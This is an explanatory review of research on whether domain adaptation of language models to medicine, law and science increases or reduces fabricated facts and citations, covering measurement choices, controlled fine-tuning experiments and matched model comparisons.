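# Does Domain Adaptation Make Specialist AI Systems Fabricate More or Less?

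## What domain adaptation is and how fabrication is counted

Domain adaptation is the further training of a general language model on text or tasks from a single field, such as medicine or law. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Building one from scratch is expensive, so developers of specialist versions usually start from a finished general model, called the base model. BioMistral, for instance, is a general model from the French company Mistral AI that was further trained on open-access biomedical papers. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) write in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* that when a more capable general model appears, a medical counterpart typically follows. Legal examples include LawGPT, which was built on Meta's Llama.

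Reasons to want such a model include cost, patient privacy and the hope that it will make less up. Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* that further training can "inherently mitigate hallucinations by injecting legal knowledge into the models". Researchers use "hallucination" broadly to mean false or unsupported output, often including plain mistakes. "Fabrication" is a narrower term for stating as real something that does not exist or has no basis, such as an invented case, study or dose.

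### How a model comes to hold facts

A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine which word it predicts. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers run a vast body of text through the model and adjust the weights to make each word that came next in the text a little more probable. The model learns facts through these adjustments because a fact helps to predict the sentences that express it. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) explains that models encode frequent facts strongly and rare ones weakly.

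Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, observed this with 150 invented facts, such as that a substance named Hoibalbali cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact. The models could recognise a fact as true before they could produce it when asked. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the ability to produce the old ones collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly. The researchers also trained the models on new answers that replaced some of the originals. The models then gave the new answers, but also accepted the old ones when asked to confirm them. A model that has learned a revised treatment guideline could plausibly also accept the old guideline as correct.

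Rare facts are where invention comes in. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a lower bound on a pretrained model's errors by treating the model as a classifier. Take a set of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and count a statement as "accepted" if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then, roughly:

error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × misclassification rate

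The exact bound subtracts two terms, which are small when false statements far outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Birthdays fit those conditions, since nothing about a person predicts the date and 364 of the possible dates are wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Docket numbers and trial sample sizes look much like birthdays in this respect.

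The bound does not apply to a model that always replies "I don't know", and later training could in principle teach a model to reply that way when it should. Kalai and colleagues argue that this training mostly teaches models to guess instead, because the usual tests give a point for a right answer and none for abstaining.

### What each kind of training changes

Continued pretraining trains a model further on next-word prediction, using a large specialist corpus. It can change how a model sounds sooner than what it knows. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) adapted eight Qwen models to German medicine and tested each at 18 points during training. Another model judged the adapted models' free-text answers against the originals'. These preference scores reached 90% of their eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens (word fragments)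 of training text, but accuracy on medical exam questions took 3.5 billion. Helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, while factuality kept improving to the end. This difference in speed is a tendency at most, because only six models allowed a direct comparison and the result fell just short of conventional significance (p = 0.06). A clinician who tries a half-adapted model and likes its answers may be responding to its style.

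Supervised fine-tuning uses example questions with target answers. For a question x and a target answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training minimises −Σ log P(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y), which makes the model more likely to write that answer word for word. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical report on adapting DeepSeek models, says that continued pretraining determines what the model knows and instruction tuning determines how it responds. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves, for a very small kind of network, that fine-tuning can make the question-and-answer format prompt the network to recall facts already in its weights, including facts that the fine-tuning examples never mention. In practice, the division between knowledge and response is less clear. Hu and colleagues wrote 3,883 of their training examples around individual legal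 provisions so that the model would learn to cite them. Target answers that contain facts new to the model can also cause errors.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, one better and one worse. Direct preference optimization, the most common version in this literature, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a reference copy of the model so that it does not drift too far. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect by scoring whole answers and rewarding high scores. What the model learns depends on how the people who built the pairs defined "better". Hu and colleagues treated answers with checked citations as better than the model's own flawed attempts. The developers of the health model in *Keepace.ai* (2026) wanted safer and more personalised answers, which is a different aim from reducing invented facts.

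Low-rank adapters let a developer do any of these kinds of training with fewer computing resources. The developer freezes the existing weights and trains a small addition to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, the addition is the product of two thin matrices. At rank 12, these hold about 98,000 numbers in total. *Efficient Training of Robust Traditional Chinese LLaMA-1B on a Single Consumer GPU* (2025) describes using rank 512 for continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, then rank 12 for preference training, in the hope of steering the model without making it forget. Training an adapter is still domain adaptation because the model uses the addition when it answers, even though the original weights are unchanged.

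Retrieval and prompting do not change the model's weights. With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for text relevant to the question and passes that text to the model with the question. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares this to an open book. A model answering from memory may give a realistic but wrong year for an obscure case, whereas with retrieval it can read the year from the record. Prompting changes only the instructions. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had models list the information a question required, rate their confidence in each item, and answer only if the average reached 0.90.

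### What counts as a fabrication

Published hallucination rates are hard to compare, partly because people define the term differently. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) applies it to any misleading medical content. Magesh and colleagues apply it to legal answers that are incorrect or cite sources that do not support them. They also report that an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, appeared to use it only for nonexistent cases, statutes and regulations.

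Fabrication, in the strict sense, means making something up. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test set of false medical answers. One constructed answer claims that gold-infused grafts gave knee-ligament surgery a 99.7% success rate in 10,543 patients, but no such trials took place. In a legal example from a real product, Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's AI research tool attributed a paragraph to the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure that does not appear in them.

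An ordinary error is a false statement about something real. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, asked GPT-5.4 to answer questions about European heart guidelines from memory. Two of its answers gave the threshold for an atrial high-rate episode as 175 beats per minute, but the guideline sets it at 170. In law, LexisNexis's tool Lexis+ AI relied on the "undue burden" standard for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

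A system can misread only a document it has been given or has retrieved. Physicians working with Kim and colleagues checked models' answers against the hospital case records the models had been given, and found one that wrongly listed an irregular pulse among a patient's emergency department findings. When a user asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, the tool retrieved a real decision, *Luther v. Locke*, and credited it to Wilgarten instead of Judge Brinkema, who wrote it.

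A real citation can also fail to support the sentence it is attached to, even when the sentence is true. Magesh and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an answer that correctly affirms a constitutional right to same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. *Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT as a Patient Education Tool* examined 30 references in answers about prostate cancer. Two could not be traced and so count as fabrications. Answers to four of the questions also included one or two citations that did not directly support the text. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, which covers seven models and 800 questions, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited.

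A result can change severalfold depending on which category of error is counted. Masimov and colleagues confirmed 59 distinct errors in their cardiology answers. Twenty-five were wrong numerical thresholds, and only six were "fabricated attribution", which they define as citing a place in the guideline for content it does not contain. By the definitions above, some of those six may be unsupported citations instead of inventions. Automatic counts can also be unreliable. In the same audit, only 45% to 51% of the claims that the checking model flagged as false were actual hallucinations. The rate of one kind of error is also a poor guide to the rate of another. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) measured unsupported claims, overclaiming and invented citations in six models and found most correlations between the measures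 close to zero.

### Two rates that can disagree

Once an evaluator has decided what to count, there remains the question of what to divide by. Let N be the number of questions asked, A the number the model answers, and F the number of answers that contain at least one fabrication. The rate per question asked is F/N and the rate per question answered is F/A. The first equals the second multiplied by A/N, the share of questions that the model answers at all (its coverage). Training that makes a model readier to answer can therefore push the two rates in opposite directions, as in this invented example:

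| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 100 | 100 |
| Questions answered | 60 | 95 |
| Answers with a fabrication | 12 | 15 |
| Rate per question answered | 20% | 15.8% |
| Rate per question asked | 12% | 15% |

A vendor could truthfully report that tuning cut fabrications per answer by a fifth, even if a hospital that put the same 100 questions to both models got three more fabrications from the tuned one. The hospital would also get 35 more answers. Whether the tuned model is better for the hospital depends on what staff do when a model abstains and how likely they are to catch a fabrication.

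In Şenol's prompting experiment, both rates fell, but by different amounts. Averaged over eleven models on a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9% of questions asked, a relative drop of 32%, and from 13.1% to 10.3% of questions answered, a relative drop of 21%. The models answered 87.6% of the questions, and the share of all questions they got right fell from 86.9% to about 79%.

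Other papers calculate "hallucination rate" with different denominators. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, divide wrong answers by all questions that the model did not get fully right, including abstentions. The medical benchmark *MedMemoryBench* (2026) does nearly the same. If every answer without a fabrication in the table above were correct, the base model would score 12 out of 52 on this measure, or 23%, and the tuned model 15 out of 20, or 75%. This is a fair measure of how a model behaves when it lacks the right answer, but a poor guide to how many fabrications a user will see. Researchers can also count by citation, so that an answer with one invented case among five scores 20% instead of 100%. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), which studies invented software packages, reports both kinds of rate and points out that refusals lower only the rate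 per response.

### Choosing the comparison

Whether adaptation makes a model fabricate more or less is three questions, one for each alternative to adaptation. A hospital or law firm considering a specialist model could instead use the base model as it is, give it documents through retrieval, or prompt it differently.

The first alternative requires a matched comparison, which tests the specialist model against its own base model on the same questions under the same conditions, so that the extra training is the only difference. Jeong and colleagues did this for ten medical language models. They chose the prompt format and worked examples separately for each model in a pair, since a prompt that suits one can handicap the other. They measured accuracy on closed-ended questions, not whether the models invented studies, so their design bears on fabrication more directly than their scores do.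 Abu Ahmad and colleagues used the same pairing to measure invented citations, but one of their pairs differs in both training and retrieval, because the scientific model OpenScholar uses retrieval and its base model does not.

A specialist model and an unrelated general model differ in more than domain adaptation. They may also differ in size, in the age and breadth of their original training text, in their preference training and in how readily they abstain. Jeong and colleagues mention that the general model Llama-3-8B beat BioMistral-7B on a leaderboard of medical questions. But BioMistral-7B was built from a different, older model, so the ranking doesn't show whether its medical training helped or harmed it.

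Such a comparison doesn't settle the other two questions either. To compare adaptation with retrieval, an evaluator needs to test the same base model with and without documents, and preferably the adapted model both ways too, since a buyer can combine adaptation with retrieval. The evaluator also needs to control for prompting. Şenol's instructions cut wrong answers by about four per hundred questions without any training, so an evaluator who lets the specialist model abstain but makes the base model answer everything will credit the training with the prompt's effect.

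## Experiments that teach models new facts

A matched comparison can show that a specialist model makes more errors than its base model, but not which part of the training caused the increase. Further training on medical text, for example, changes a model's style, vocabulary and knowledge at once. Several research groups have therefore run smaller experiments that vary only how many of the training examples contain facts new to the model.

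Most of these experiments use trivia questions with short answers and count wrong answers. A wrong answer such as placing Milan in Greece is an ordinary error, not a fabrication in the strict sense. The results are still relevant to fabrication, because a model that has lost a fact and answers anyway must substitute something else for it.

### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, devised the basic method. They took PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Before any training, they put each question to the model with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For every prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 more answers drawn with some randomness. They then sorted the facts into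 four categories:

| Category | Result before training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Most probable answer right with every prompt | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Most probable answer right with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | Most probable answer never right, but a random draw sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
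| Unknown | No answer right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The categories describe one model's knowledge, so a developer who starts from a different base model has to sort the facts again. The sorting took more than 15 million runs of the model, at 170 answers per question.

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size in which the share of Unknown facts ranged from 0% to 100%. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set and tested it on facts that did not appear in the training examples, so it had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining.

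The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the rest. Its accuracy on a separate set of development questions peaked after five to ten epochs (passes through the training data), when it had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the Unknown ones. A model trained to that point without the Unknown examples had almost the same test accuracy. After 50 epochs, the model had learned the whole training set, and the Unknown examples had lowered its test accuracy in proportion to their share of the training data.

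A simple formula fits the results well (R² = 0.86). If K and U are the fractions of the training set made up of known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far, then:

test accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

By this formula, learning all the Unknown examples in a training set that is half Unknown lowers accuracy by about four points. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% at epoch 50. Accuracy was low throughout because many test questions concerned facts the model had never learned.

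The loss is easier to see in facts the model knew well. When Gekhman and colleagues trained only on Unknown facts, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs. Accuracy also suffered on seven types of question that were absent from training. The effect there was smaller, with a coefficient on U of −3.0, compared with −8.3 for the types in training. For example, teaching the model the locations of unfamiliar places could make it worse at naming a company's founder.

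The coefficient on K was positive. Fine-tuning on facts the model already partly knew made it better at recalling such facts, and a training set made up entirely of MaybeKnown facts gave the best overall accuracy, 43.6%. Domain adaptation could therefore reduce errors without adding knowledge, by making existing knowledge easier to recall.

### Watching known facts disappear

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on three open models and looked more closely at what the new facts displaced. They used only the two extreme categories, training the models on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts of four types, such as the country a place is in or the language of a written work. They then tested the models on HighlyKnown facts held out of training. They counted a wrong answer as a hallucination if the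 model had answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning.

In their main model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on these held-out facts rose to 93% in the first epoch or two, as the model picked up the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts, and stopped falling once the model had learned them all. When the researchers trained on the 8,000 known facts alone, held-out accuracy stayed near 96%. This control is the best evidence that new facts cause the loss, since both runs used the same question format and training method.

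The two larger models, with seven and eight billion parameters, also lost accuracy, but somewhat less. They ended at 85% to 86% on the held-out facts, compared with 95% to 97% when trained only on known facts. Accuracy fell more on facts that a model knew less firmly. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MaybeKnown facts outside the training set fell from about 64% to 43%.

A model can lose facts it already knew even when the training set contains no new ones. Kaplan and colleagues found that training only on HighlyKnown facts cut accuracy on WeaklyKnown ones from roughly 16% to under 5%, a worse result than training on the full mixture. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) used low-rank adapters to train two models only on MaybeKnown facts. In Qwen2-7B, more than half of those facts became HighlyKnown, but about 9% of the facts that had been HighlyKnown dropped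 to WeaklyKnown or Unknown. In LLaMA3-8B, about 1% of HighlyKnown facts dropped in this way. Some facts change category on a retest even without training.

### Why learning one fact damages another

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations. The first is imitated answering. Every training example shows the model giving an answer, including to questions it can't answer, so it learns to answer even when it lacks the information. The second is limited capacity, in which new facts push out old ones because the model has run out of room. The third is interference, in which the model stores similar things in overlapping ways, so changing one disturbs the others.

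To tell these explanations apart, the researchers invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Half of the experiments used names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. The others used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the model were learning to answer every question, both kinds of name should do equal harm, since both are unknown to it. If it were running out of capacity to store facts, the harm should depend on the number of facts and not on the kind of name.

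The model learned all the invented facts in every condition. With a million name-like places, its accuracy on real places fell 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, it never fell more than four points, even at a million facts. Kaplan and colleagues also tested two intermediate kinds of name, made by replacing one or two pieces of an invented name with pieces of an identifier. With 10,000 facts of each kind, accuracy fell 2.1 points for random identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for the two mixtures, and 10.3 for fully name-like places. The losses were larger for kinds of name that the base model, before any fine-tuning, represented internally as more similar to real cities.

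They explain the pattern by treating the model's memory as a table that links a vector for each subject, its key, to a vector for each answer. A training step on a new subject j also changes the score of every possible answer for an old subject h:

change in an answer's score for h ≈ η × a × (kⱼ · kₕ)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and a is how strongly the step favours that answer. The product kⱼ · kₕ measures how much the two subjects' keys overlap. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because their keys overlap a good deal. One such step rarely matters, but after thousands of them "Greece" can overtake "Italy", and this happens sooner if "Italy" had only a slight lead to begin with. The calculation greatly simplifies the network, and Kaplan and colleagues use it to predict which facts are most at risk,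 not how many the model will lose.

This experiment is strong evidence against imitated answering as the reason models lose facts they once had. It does not test whether fine-tuning also makes a model more likely to guess at questions it could never answer, because the model had answered every test question correctly before fine-tuning.

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem using 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They taught a small Qwen model the facts about 2,000 of them through continued pretraining and left the other 1,000 unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about these people, using unknown people for one of the four attributes and known people for the rest.

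Accuracy on the birth years of known people outside the fine-tuning set was 25.2% when the birth-year questions used in training were about unknown people, compared with 54.9% when all the training questions were about known people. Results for the other attributes were similar. Stopping early largely avoided the damage for Gekhman and colleagues, but it would not have done so here, because one epoch of training gave much the same result as the default three. Even a 32-billion-parameter model lost about three quarters of its accuracy on the affected attribute, though it lost only about 3% on the other attributes and 10% on questions drawn from Wikidata.

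Dang and colleagues found that the harm depended mostly on whether any familiar examples of an attribute remained in the training set. Replacing a modest share of the birth-year examples with examples about unknown people did little harm as long as the other birth-year examples stayed. When those were removed as well, even a few unknown examples did severe harm. Some of that harm may reflect less training in recalling familiar birth years. Still, the finding suggests that a developer should look at more than the overall share of new facts. For example, a legal training set could be 95% familiar but include docket numbers only for cases that are new to the model.

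Dang and colleagues also looked at attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words when it predicts the next one. After training on unknown people, the model gave less weight to the person's name in the question and more to the surrounding words. This could lead to fluent wrong answers, in which the model responds to "When was … born?" with a year, but not that person's year. The damage also spread mainly to questions with similar wording. In one set of reasoning tasks, accuracy fell by 17% to 19% on reworded questions that shared most of their words with the training task, even if the meaning had changed, and by about 6% to 7% on questions with different wording. Kaplan and colleagues, who varied the names rather than the surrounding words, also found that new facts did the most damage to questions that resembled them.

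### Training methods that limit the loss

If a developer wants the model to learn the new facts, Kaplan and colleagues recommend self-distillation. They first train the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learns the question format, and keep a frozen copy. They then train on the full mixture with an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = next-word loss on the training examples + λ × divergence from the frozen copy

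The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for each next word have moved from those of the copy, and λ sets its weight (they used 1). The model can still learn a new answer, but it is penalized for changing its other predictions. The method doesn't need the original pretraining text, which the developer of a specialist model rarely has.

With self-distillation, held-out accuracy fell about two points from its peak instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts:

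| Training method (1.5-billion-parameter model) | New facts learned | Held-out known facts right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | none offered | 95.8% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Low-rank adapter, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |

In this experiment, a low-rank adapter prevented only about a third of the loss of original facts, even though it leaves the original weights unchanged. Penalties on how far the weights could move did no better. According to Kaplan and colleagues, such penalties limit the size of a change regardless of which stored facts it disturbs.

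For the last two rows of the table, the researchers froze parts of the network. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation separately. When the researchers trained only the attention layers, the model learned the question format and kept its old facts, but it learned almost none of the new ones. This would suit a hospital that wants discharge summaries in its house style, but not one that wants the model to learn a new formulary. Forgetting may also be harder to prevent in larger models. In an appendix on the seven- and eight-billion-parameter models, Kaplan and colleagues report that limiting training to the attention weights did not prevent forgetting, and that they had to train only one of the four sets of weights inside the attention layers.

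They also tested both methods on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers in which facts appear only incidentally. Standard fine-tuning ended 7.4 points below the highest factual accuracy reached in any run, compared with 1.7 for self-distillation and 0.9 for training only attention. But standard fine-tuning ended only 2.6 points below the base model, a difference of about six of the 229 test questions, so the damage from ordinary instruction data may be too small to notice.

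Dang and colleagues propose a less demanding remedy: finishing training with a batch of familiar facts. When familiar facts made up the last 20% of the training data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained on familiar facts alone. Shuffling the same examples through the training set helped much less. The remedy worked even for attributes that the final batch did not cover, which suggests that it restores the model's attention to names rather than only refreshing particular facts. Developers can also avoid the problem by filtering out unfamiliar facts or rewriting the training answers to fit what the model already knows.

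### Grading that rewards a guess

Forgetting explains why a model lacks an answer, but not why it gives one anyway. Kalai and colleagues blame the usual tests, which penalise a wrong answer no more than an abstention. If a model has a 30% chance of being right about a trial's sample size, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing is therefore the better choice whenever the model has any chance of being right. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though its scoring guide might still rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

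They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then gains from answering only if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to p > t. At a threshold of 0.9 the penalty is nine points, so the 30% guess has an expected score of −6. Retrieval does not remove the incentive, because under ordinary grading a guess still beats an abstention whenever the search finds nothing useful.

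The argument is mathematically sound about scores, but it is not an experiment, and how strongly benchmarks shape a model depends on how its developers use them. It still applies fairly directly to domain adaptation. Developers often judge medical models by accuracy on exam questions, and a team that keeps the highest-scoring version will prefer a model that guesses over one that knows just as much but abstains when unsure.

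Gekhman and colleagues took the training set in which half the examples were Unknown and replaced the answer to each Unknown example with "I don't know". The model trained on the original answers answered every test question, and after 50 epochs it was right 38.8% of the time. The model trained on the relabelled set answered 55.6% of the questions and was right on 61.8% of those. As a share of all questions asked, wrong answers fell from 61% to 21%, while right answers fell only from 39% to 34%. Relabelling also stopped longer training from reducing accuracy on the questions the model answered. The same unfamiliar questions can therefore teach a model to guess or to abstain, depending on the answers the developer pairs with them.

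### Learning facts from a restated corpus

Other studies show that further training can work well for adding knowledge if the training data presents each fact in enough different forms, though the experiments so far might suggest otherwise.

Training on the original documents alone does little to teach a model new facts. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found simple continued pretraining on a small corpus ineffective, and instead used the small corpus to generate a larger one for training. In *KItCAT* (2026), plain next-word training on four corpora gave an average score of 17.6 on questions about their contents. Randomly corrupting some of the input words during training, which makes it harder for the model to memorise the exact text, raised the average to 27.7.

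In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model devise its own ways to study each document, such as timelines, analogies and quizzes, and then use them to write new training text. They tested an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on obscure questions with answers in Wikipedia. It got 7% right before training, 16% after repeated training on the original articles, 26% after training on paraphrases and 66% after training on this new text. The base model also scored 66% when it was given the relevant articles, so training matched perfect retrieval on these questions.

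Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, got still closer to complete recall on a smaller corpus. They used seven fixed prompts to rewrite 200 Wikipedia passages in forms such as case studies, discussions and teachers' explanations, producing up to 3,200 versions of each passage. Training on these versions raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on questions about the passages, answered from memory, from 31.3% to 91.3%. Without this training, the model scored 91.4% when given the passages. Using only five rewrites per passage, as an earlier method did, gave 58.2%.

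These results conflict less with the forgetting experiments than they seem to. Kaplan and colleagues' models also learned the new facts, and the harm was to other facts. Tang and colleagues tested only the material they had taught, so their study can't show whether the model forgot anything else.

Lin and colleagues found that as they added more Wikipedia articles to the training set, the model's recall of the original ones fell. A higher learning rate let the model learn more but worsened its performance on a separate set of general questions. Mixing in a large amount of ordinary pretraining text reversed that decline and, to the researchers' surprise, also restored recall of the target facts. Training on all of Wikipedia this way raised the model's score on the obscure questions in the SimpleQA benchmark from 7.3% to 23.5%. Its scores on two tests of more ordinary trivia also rose, from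 29.0% to 31.2% and from 64.3% to 68.5%. A model can therefore learn many facts at that scale without a net loss elsewhere, at least on those tests.

Dang and colleagues, by contrast, found that continued pretraining can make a model less accurate on facts it had already learned. They ran a second round of it on question-and-answer text about unknown people, and the harm was mild when the model received few weight updates. With a batch size of one, which meant many more updates, accuracy on known people's birth years was 1.9%, compared with 41.9% when the second round covered only known people. Their text was narrow and repetitive, whereas Lin and colleagues used varied text and mixed in general material. These contrasts in training text probably explain much of the disagreement, but no experiment has yet varied them one at a time while tracking both new and old facts.

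The successful methods are also expensive and can introduce errors. Tang and colleagues' final corpus was about 4,000 times as long as the original passages, and the Qwen model itself wrote all of it before the training began. The researchers told the model to keep strictly to the source text, because any error in a rewriting becomes training material. A hospital using this method on a treatment guideline could not check 3,200 versions of each page for such errors.

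The errors that remain after recall improves can still be harmful. Lin and colleagues asked one of their weaker intermediate models who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. It answered Geoffrey Hinton, who won the award in another year that the source document also mentioned. This resembles crediting a real judge with somebody else's opinion. For questions that required reasoning, supplying documents still worked better than training. On a benchmark of questions about company filings, the best trained model scored 27%, while the base model scored 44% when given the right documents. Both studies report accuracy without separating abstentions from wrong answers, so we can't tell from them how often the models invented something when recall failed.

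### How far the results carry to medicine and law

Most of the controlled experiments used models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading general models. Dang and colleagues' test of a 32-billion-parameter model is some evidence that the effect persists at larger sizes, but it used invented biographies. Hospitals and law firms that run models on their own computers often choose sizes close to those in the experiments, so this limitation matters less for them than for customers of a large commercial model.

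A bigger difference is in the answers. A program can check whether a short answer such as "Italy" is right, but a clinical summary or legal memorandum contains dozens of claims, some inferred from documents and some recalled, along with citations that may or may not support them. Gekhman and colleagues caution that their advice to filter out unknown facts still needs testing on long answers. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (Porwal and colleagues, 2026), a small study of open-ended answers, found that a Llama 2 model tuned on software documentation wrote answers nearly twice as long as the reference ones, but the study did not test the base model on the same questions.

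It's also unclear how many of the facts in a specialist corpus are new to a modern base model. General models have been trained on a great deal of published medicine and case law. A corpus of textbooks might consist mostly of facts that the model can already recall some of the time, in which case training could make recall more reliable, as it did for MaybeKnown facts. A hospital's own protocols or a firm's unreported cases would contain more Unknown facts. Few developers publish such a breakdown, though they could use Gekhman and colleagues' sorting method to produce one for any material that they can turn into short questions.

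If interference is the main cause of forgetting, models may be especially prone to forget when they learn specialist material, because many of its names are similar. Drug names often resemble one another, as hydroxyzine and hydralazine do, and thousands of court cases have near-identical captions. Kaplan and colleagues' account predicts that teaching a model new names similar to those it already knows would disturb its memory of the old ones more than teaching it unrelated facts would. None of these experiments tested that prediction on drugs or court cases. Matched comparisons of finished specialist models with their base models come closer because they use real professional text, but they can't isolate the cause.

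## Medical and scientific models compared with general ones

Abu Ahmad and colleagues come closest to directly testing whether finished specialist models invent more references. They compared seven scientific models with the general models they were built on. Their benchmark, SciFactCheck, covers 2,500 concepts, 500 from each of five fields ranging from engineering to philosophy. Most of the concepts come from highly cited survey articles. Each model wrote a 200-word paragraph about each concept without being given any documents, and was then prompted for references to support the paragraph.

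### Three kinds of error in scientific writing

The researchers measured unverifiable claims, overclaims and attribution errors. An unverifiable claim has no support in trustworthy sources. Their example is that mindfulness meditation activates the parasympathetic nervous system in 73% of clinical cases. An overclaim is an exaggeration, such as saying that cognitive behavioural therapy eliminates all symptoms of depression. Attribution errors are mostly references to publications that do not exist, so they are the closest of the three to fabrication in the strict sense.

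To find attribution errors, software looked up each reference in CrossRef, a registry of scholarly publications, and counted it as real if a registered title was at least 90% similar. The software ignored authors and years, so a real title with invented authors would pass. It also did not check whether the publication supported the paragraph. If a model lists n references and v of them are real, then:

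precision = v/n

recall = v/5, up to a maximum of 1

citation score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The 5 is the median number of references per prompt across all the models. The table gives each pair's average citation score and a separate score for how far the survey article supported the claims in the paragraph. Each cell lists the general model first and the scientific model second.

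| Pair | Citation score | References per prompt | Claim support score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenScholar-8B | 0.400, 0.327 | 9.3, 5.7 | 0.650, 0.628 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SciLitLLM1.5-7B | 0.250, 0.212 | 8.0, 5.6 | 0.652, 0.598 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SciLitLLM1.5-14B | 0.323, 0.278 | 5.7, 5.5 | 0.667, 0.604 |
| Qwen3-8B, S1-Base-8B | 0.274, 0.164 | 12.5, 5.9 | 0.671, 0.605 |
| Qwen3-32B, S1-Base-32B | 0.373, 0.231 | 7.7, 5.7 | 0.660, 0.608 |
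| Tulu-2-7B, SciTulu-7B | 0.059, 0.013 | 1.1, 0.2 | 0.627, 0.632 |
| Tulu-2-70B, SciTulu-70B | 0.300, 0.177 | 5.1, 2.1 | 0.656, 0.655 |

The scientific model has the lower citation score in all seven pairs, even the one with OpenScholar, which uses retrieval. But the score also penalises short reference lists, so a lower score does not necessarily mean more invented references. A model that lists two references, both real, scores 0.57, while one that lists ten, five of them invented, scores 0.67. Every scientific model in the table listed fewer references than its base model.

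By a rough calculation, the difference in the number of references alone could account for well over half of the 0.11 gap in score between Qwen3-8B and S1-Base-8B. If exactly a fifth of each model's references were real, the score would be about 0.29 at 12.5 references per prompt and about 0.22 at 5.9, a gap of 0.07. The Qwen2.5-14B pair is more informative because the two models listed almost the same number of references on average. The scientific model's score was 0.045 lower, which suggests that it invented a slightly larger share of its references. The Tulu-2-7B pair provides very little evidence, since both models tended to copy the two sample references in the prompt, which the researchers did not count.

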